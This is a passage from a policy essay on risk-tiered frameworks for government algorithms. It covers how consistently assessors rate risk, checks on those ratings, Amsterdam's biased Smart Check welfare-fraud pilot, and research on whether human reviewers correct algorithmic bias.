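The toolkits in the sample don't cover what happens when the conversation goes badly. One is meant for "good-faith actors", and a set of cards from the design firm IDEO calls for every team member to feel able to "raise this Pause flag". Neither idea helps much if a manager ignores the flag. Only one of the 27 toolkits has resources to help workers organize so that they have some power to insist on a pause.

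A risk worksheet could offer modest protection by keeping the first rating on record. If an analyst rates a tool high and a manager changes the rating to medium, the worksheet would show both ratings, the manager's name and the reason. The manager could still make the change, but an auditor could find it later.

### Do assessors agree with each other?

Some wrong ratings have nothing to do with incentives, because two impartial people can read the same description and choose different levels. There seems to be no published study in which several assessors rate the overall risk of the same government algorithm. Researchers have measured agreement on related tasks, usually with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

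κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance matters a great deal when most systems are low risk. Suppose two assessors each rate 90 of 100 systems low and 10 high, and they agree on 80. If they had assigned those ratings at random, they would have agreed on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or −0.11, which is slightly worse than chance. The assessors never rate the same system high, so all 80 agreements are on low ratings.

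*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that two assessors scored the strength of security safeguards from 0 to 3 in 30 instances. They gave the same score in 18 and were within one level in 29. Kappa was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how much credit a near miss received. In a tiered framework, a one-level difference can decide whether a person has to make the final decision, even if it may not matter much for a general impression of a system's security.

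The two assessors disagreed mostly when documents described a safeguard but contained no direct evidence that it was in place. In unclear cases, they chose the lower score for the safeguard. California could apply the same rule to its inventory, which describes staff training, accuracy checks and appeals for its high-risk systems but does not give an error rate for any of those systems.

The EU's AI Act also sorts systems into risk levels. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that companies and agencies that provide or deploy AI will have to assess risk when they classify their own systems. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) describes a web tool for guiding practitioners through that classification and says that applying the rules is "far from straightforward."

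Legal training does not remove the need for judgment either. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters independently sorted 87 of the Act's requirements into categories. Agreement between pairs of raters, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. The raters agreed most about duties to keep documents and least about which requirements pointed to risks specific to AI. Sorting requirements is a different task from rating a system's risk, but the results suggest that agreement falls as a question calls for more expertise.

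Experts can disagree even more when the subject is harm to people. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI responses about mental health. About 27 percent of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. The experts differed most on the highest-stakes items. The study attributes the disagreement to different professional principles, so clearer instructions might not have helped much. A caseworker and a civil liberties lawyer could disagree about a child-welfare tool for similar reasons.

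People can agree much more closely when the questions are narrow. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a system that lets AI agents make payments, eight people practiced on two examples and then answered 21 specific questions about each threat. The researchers calculated severity levels from the answers, and these matched the original assessor's levels in 111 of 120 cases. Some of those matches would have happened by chance, and questions about security threats probably have more definite answers than questions about historic bias. Even so, the result is a further reason to base severity levels on observable facts, and it supports using a published rule to convert those facts into a level.

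High agreement does not prove that ratings are right. California's agencies were unanimous in their first inventory. A city can learn more by having outsiders rate some of the same systems as the project teams and checking whether the teams' ratings tend to be lower or higher. Suppose they disagree on 12 of 40 systems. If the teams' ratings are lower in 6 cases and higher in 6, the scale is probably vague. If they are lower in 11, vagueness is a poor explanation, because if lower and higher ratings were equally likely, at least 11 of the 12 would be lower only about 3 times in 1,000.

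### What checking the ratings would cost

Independent review is the most direct remedy, but having outsiders review everything would be expensive. The estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars a year for California gives some idea of the cost officials expect. However, it came out while the state was reporting that it had no such systems, and Porat said he couldn't fully explain the mismatch.

Checking a random sample takes much less time. Suppose 20 of a city's 200 low-rated systems should be rated high. A reviewer who checks 30 at random has about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20. At two days per system, that is 60 days of work a year. If only 4 systems have the wrong rating, the chance falls to about 48 percent, so a sample is much better at detecting widespread underrating than a few isolated mistakes. Random checks also give departments a reason to rate carefully,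 because any low rating might be checked. The reviewer needs the authority to change ratings, since otherwise the review is only advisory.

Publication is a cheaper check, but it works only if the city publishes its reasons for low ratings as well as high ones. A spreadsheet of "no" answers gives outsiders nothing to dispute. The statements California published in 2026 for the seven withdrawn systems are more useful. For instance, the rehabilitation department wrote that its case-data system only compiles data, a claim that someone who knows the system could challenge.

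Copeland and Glaberson argue that regulating by transparency is bound to fail. They say it accepts from the start that agencies may adopt these systems, then builds a costly bureaucracy around them. They also point to New York's police, who have responded to a disclosure law with vague descriptions of their technology. They are right that disclosure without verification is weak. But California's false answer lasted less than a year and a half, and it probably would have lasted longer if the state had not had to publish it. The employment department, which had refused to confirm that it used fraud scores, now describes them in a public document. Still, disclosure did not change how any of the six systems treats people. It also depends on journalists and researchers having time to read what agencies publish, and few cities get as much of their attention as the state does.

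Residents may know about effects that neither the agency nor the vendor has noticed. Data & Society's May 2026 guide, which drew on 18 months of trials, describes two 90-minute sessions that a city holds with each community group. The first is an introduction to AI, and the second is mostly a discussion of the proposed system. The city needs an accessible room, trained interpreters, food, childcare, gift cards for participants, a payment to each community organization, and someone to answer questions afterward.

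The guide gives no cost estimate for this. With five groups and ten sessions of 12 people each, giving every participant a $50 gift card per session would cost $6,000. Paying each organization $500 would add $2,500. The sessions would take 15 hours in total, and staff would need much longer to prepare them and analyze the results. The $8,500 in payments would be a small sum for a system that decides who gets housing aid but far too much for one that sorts pothole complaints.

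Data & Society advises starting as early as possible, ideally while the city is still defining the problem, and making the final report public. The method does not measure how much a system would change people's lives, so residents' comments can't replace an error rate, but they can show that a rating rests on a false assumption. For example, if staff rate a benefits tool as medium risk because anyone can appeal, but people at three of the five groups have never heard of the appeals process, the rating should go up.

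A city will probably hold these sessions only for systems it already considers risky, so a system wrongly rated low-risk won't get one. To partly make up for this, the city could ask the same community organizations once a year which automated decisions their members are having trouble with, then check how it rated the systems behind those decisions.

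## Do the matched mitigations reduce harm?

A tiered framework protects people only if the safeguards attached to a high rating work, and staff rarely have to show that they do. *Putting AI ethics to work*, a review that compares AI ethics tools with older forms of risk assessment, describes mitigation in those older forms as "changing the risk score". A score can change as soon as someone writes "human review" on a worksheet, even if the reviewer never catches a mistake.

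No study seems to compare outcomes for residents in cities with and without a tiered framework. The available evidence is about particular measures. Amsterdam has an unusually full record of what happened when a city applied many of them to one algorithm.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators. The investigators may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check, which the city began designing in 2019, was supposed to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. The city expected it to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

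Officials had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm in a hunt for childcare benefit fraud that wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, and the city's own entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describe the safeguards:

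- a type of model whose predictions staff can trace back to each input
- 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, with no gender, nationality, age or postal code
- assessments of the effects on data protection and human rights
- reviews by the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of which approved the project
- three employees between a flag and a decision: one to check whether the flag was justified, one to investigate and one to decide
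- training and written instructions to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily
- bias tests before launch, on the caseworkers' choices as well as the model's, and monitoring during the pilot

In the fall of 2021, staff also took the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others. The council's comments led the city to use fewer inputs and leave out age. In March 2022 the council still wrote that the experiment "should be discontinued". It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with the experiment.

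### The bias and the attempt to remove it

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model gave each applicant a risk score and flagged everyone above 0.56. To test it for bias, the city had to choose a definition of fairness, and the choice mattered a great deal. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results on four measures. "Blameless" means investigators saw no need to investigate the application.

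| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were blameless | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of blameless applicants it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse on the third measure and non-Dutch applicants worse on the other three. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

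Groups can be equal on that measure and still be very unequal on another. The figures imply that about 53 percent of the Dutch applicants and 40 percent of the non-Dutch applicants were blameless. If the city had reduced wrong flags to 13.7 percent of all non-Dutch applicants, the same share as for Dutch applicants, the model would still have flagged 34 percent of blameless non-Dutch applicants (13.7 / 40.3), compared with 26 percent of blameless Dutch applicants.

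In the first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The caseworkers' mistakes, by contrast, more often affected women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. It gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more among past cases that had warranted investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. In its Algorithm Register entry, the city told the public that the model assessed applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally.

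### What happened in the pilot

Between April and August 2023 (the city and Lighthouse Reports give slightly different dates), the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. It increased the number of investigations instead of reducing it, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'. It was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The first model had been more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants.

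Lighthouse Reports has a convincing explanation for the extra flags, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of welfare recipients. A cut-off that suited the training data was therefore too low for ordinary applicants, and raising it could have fixed the excess flags.

Some of the difference may have been due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a difference of about 22 percent. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least that large would appear about 15 percent of the time. The same 22 percent difference would be stronger evidence of bias if wrong flags were much more common.

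Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about another year to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later told the city council that a pilot showing "enormous bias" would have been very hard to justify. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

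### Which safeguards worked?

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, told the reporters that Amsterdam had used every tool in the responsible-AI kit on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea." The record at least partly supports this criticism. The impact assessments, the outside approvals and the bias test on the corrected model all supported going ahead, but the pilot contradicted the two main claims behind the project. A framework that gives credit for safeguards before launch, as Canada's does, could have lowered Smart Check's risk score while the city still believed those claims.

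The pilot is good evidence for safeguards. The city had said what it would judge the model on, collected results for each group, and had an official with the authority to stop the pilot. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. It suspended that model only after journalists had found bias against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. Comparing two cities is not an experiment, but the difference is what one would expect if testing on real cases helps.

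A high tier should therefore require trial results as well as documents. The trial can begin without putting anyone at risk. Amsterdam had tested its first model by having investigators recheck the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Repeating this test on new applications might have revealed the same problems in the corrected model without exposing anyone to a needless investigation.

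A trial is also more useful if the city can compare the model with its staff on the same cases. Accounts differ on whether the pilot allowed this. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a direct comparison impossible.

Community engagement produced an accurate warning that the city did not have to heed. The Participation Council objected partly because the project might lead to discrimination, but it could only advise. The elected city council had little more influence, since it learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to start. If a framework lists engagement as a mitigation for a high-risk system, it should also state what happens when the people consulted object.

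### Measures that create new risks

Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the first model was already more likely to flag full-time parents than others, and reweighting the data inadvertently widened that gap. The city had not checked for this effect, which was discovered only when reporters had the city run their tests.

Few frameworks prompt anyone to look for such effects. In a 2023 mapping study of 16 AI risk frameworks, Xia and colleagues found that five specify mitigations, seven include them without specifying them clearly, and four don't cover them. Only two consider the risks that a mitigation creates or leaves behind, and both do so briefly. The New South Wales government's framework includes the question "Are there any residual risks?" A framework from ECP, a Dutch organization, includes one about whether the system could still cause significant or irreversible harm after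 the planned mitigations.

The four wrongly include San Francisco's toolkit, perhaps because the researchers coded only Part 1, so the number should be three.

The finding about leftover risk is more relevant to the toolkit. A team that chose performance monitoring from Part 2 could check whether its other measures were working, while a team that chose only a review board might never find out. The study can't show how much this matters in practice, because the researchers read the frameworks but did not test whether using them prevented harm.

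### Can people correct an algorithm?

Human review is the most common safeguard in the frameworks described so far, and some, such as Canada's, require it for high-risk systems.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that human oversight policies rest on an untested assumption. He surveyed 41 of these policies and compared what they require of people with research on how people behave. The research suggests that people often follow bad advice from an algorithm, and that when they override it, they often override good advice.

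Green's second objection is that if the reviewer can't do the job, the rule gives a false sense of security and makes it easier to adopt a faulty tool. It also lets the agency and the vendor blame the employee who approved the result. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their form of human review works. They would have to submit both for public approval before adopting the tool.

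Recent experiments mostly support the first objection. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI recommendations, some racially biased. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. With a moderately biased AI, their choices matched its bias, whichever group it favored. With a severely biased AI, their choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations. In a Brookings commentary, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the researchers conclude that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short.

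Most of those rules are meant for professionals, who did not do much better. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 people who worked in hiring or banking in Italy and Germany. Each person chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, alone or with advice from one of two AI systems. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" one used both and favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

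Participants followed the fair and generic systems equally often, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Without either system, they tended to favor women. The fair system removed that preference, and the generic one turned it into a preference for men. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

Participants often overrode the system's advice. Even when a system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. But they overrode the advice partly to suit their own preferences, so the overrides did not cancel out the system's bias. The biased system may have been more attractive in the experiment than it would be in an office, because pay depended on how well the chosen applicants performed, and most participants would have earned more by following either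 system every time.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters, suggests the opposite. It scored gender fairness at several stages of recruiting, with a higher score meaning more equal treatment. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on their own and 0.791 after recruiters had reviewed them. Searches by hand without the recommendations scored 0.813. The highest score came from searches by hand after recruiters had reviewed the recommendations, so recruiters and the AI together seem to have been fairer than either alone.

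### Evidence from child protection

Research on call screeners in Allegheny County is the best-known evidence that people can correct an algorithm's bias. The screeners see the county's risk score but can usually disregard it. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares the screeners' decisions with what the tool alone would have done. The table gives the share of children the county investigated, or would have investigated, in cases where screeners had discretion.

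| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool, 2016–2018 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (estimate) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

These figures replace those in an earlier paper by the same team, after the county supplied better data. The original gaps were 9 points for screeners with the tool and 20 for the tool alone, so the main finding did not change.

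A finding about accuracy changed when the analysis was corrected. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and the screeners for 46.5 percent. In the corrected one, the screeners were slightly more accurate, at 50.4 percent compared with 48.4 percent for the tool. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

The size of the tool's gap depends on the cut-off. The tool labels 58 percent of the children high risk, and the estimate assumes that the county would investigate all of them. If the county investigated only the children with the very highest scores, for whom investigation is the default, it would investigate 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children. That gap of 11.7 points is smaller but still wider than the screeners' gap.

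The screeners prevented the tool from adding to the racial gap, as a mitigation should. But the gap was about the same as before the county had a tool (see the first two rows of the table), so this is evidence that human review prevented a new harm, not that the tool and the screeners together made the system fairer.

A randomized trial in another US county did find a benefit. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 children whose families had been reported to child protection. For randomly selected families, the teams deciding whom to investigate could see a risk score much like Allegheny's. Children in that group later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the control group, although the teams investigated the same proportion of families in both groups.

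Teams with the tool were no more likely than teams without it to investigate children with high scores, so following the score does not explain their results. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to piece together a family's history, so they spent more of the discussion on who had custody, which other children were in the home and what had recently changed. When they investigated, they were more likely to find an injured child.

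Teams with the tool also investigated fewer Black children with low scores. This result calls for caution because only 170 children in the trial were Black, about 4 percent of the total, and the reductions in health disparities between groups were not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams and the algorithm together did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they calculated this rather than testing it, since the county could not legally let the algorithm decide. The trial is part of a research program led by the developers of the Allegheny tool.

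### What a reviewer needs

The results may differ because the reviewers had different knowledge to draw on. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, the AI used only facts that the participants could also see, so a participant who disagreed with it had little to go on except a different opinion about those facts. Child protection workers knew what the caller had said, which the score did not include. They also knew from experience what happens after an investigation, and in the trial they could talk to colleagues. Other differences between the studies could matter too, but this one fits most of the results.

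A rule that "a person makes the final decision" does little if that person sees only the score and the data behind it and has two minutes per case. A city can check for these conditions. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted clearer guidance on when to override the algorithm and feedback on whether past decisions had turned out well. Few government reviewers seem to get such guidance or feedback.

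Counting overrides doesn't show whether review works. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers overturn 10 percent of them. If reviewers overturn recommendations without regard to whether they are wrong, they will correct 10 mistakes and create 90 new ones, raising the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 180. If 80 of their 100 overrides are corrections, the number will fall to 40. An agency can tell which is happening only by checking a sample of cases afterward, including ones where the reviewer agreed with the tool.

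Until it has done that, a team shouldn't assume that human review removes a fixed share of the risk. Caseworkers who can phone the family might catch 60 percent of a tool's errors, while those who can only reread the file might catch far fewer.

### The case for refusing to use the algorithm

In *Ban or Restrict Local Government Use of Harmful AI Technologies*, the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, advises local governments to avoid algorithms, especially in critical decisions about people's lives and livelihoods. It argues that cities mostly use them to reduce access to help such as health care and unemployment benefits, that this continues even with the best mitigation techniques, and that some of the resulting decisions cannot be put right.

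Its point about mitigation relies on the reporting on Amsterdam, which supports only part of it. Smart Check shows that a city can apply the recommended measures and still have an unfair model, but not that the harm persists, because the city noticed the problem and stopped. The argument about irreversible decisions is stronger, since monitoring finds mistakes only after they happen.

The usual defense of biased algorithms is that people are biased too. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said that stopping was a decision to return to a biased process. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Amsterdam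 promised a report on its caseworkers' bias but has postponed it several times.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that refusing an algorithm ends the discrimination. It is a weaker defense of a particular tool, which still has to do better than the staff it replaces. Smart Check did not do better in its pilot. The people affected already knew about the existing discrimination. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing system was discriminatory and said the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on other problems, such as benefits that don't keep up with the cost of living.

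A framework can also include refusal as its highest tier. The toolkit lets a team recommend dropping a project, and San José bans some uses outright. Green rejects a ban on all government algorithms but similarly holds that some should not be used even with human oversight. Amsterdam has in effect created such a tier for using AI to evaluate welfare applications. "We're not going to do that anymore," said Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

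For uses that a city does allow, the AI Now Institute calls for a right to opt out beforehand, prompt notice afterward, and an appeal to a human reviewer in which people can correct wrong information. Such an appeal has an advantage over routine review because the person appealing can supply facts that neither the algorithm nor the first reviewer had. The opt-out is harder to offer in fraud detection, where the people a city most wants to check would be the first to use it.

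A refusal can also apply to one use of a technology rather than all of its uses. De Zwart, who opposed Smart Check from the start, suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. It might use much of the same data, but someone flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.
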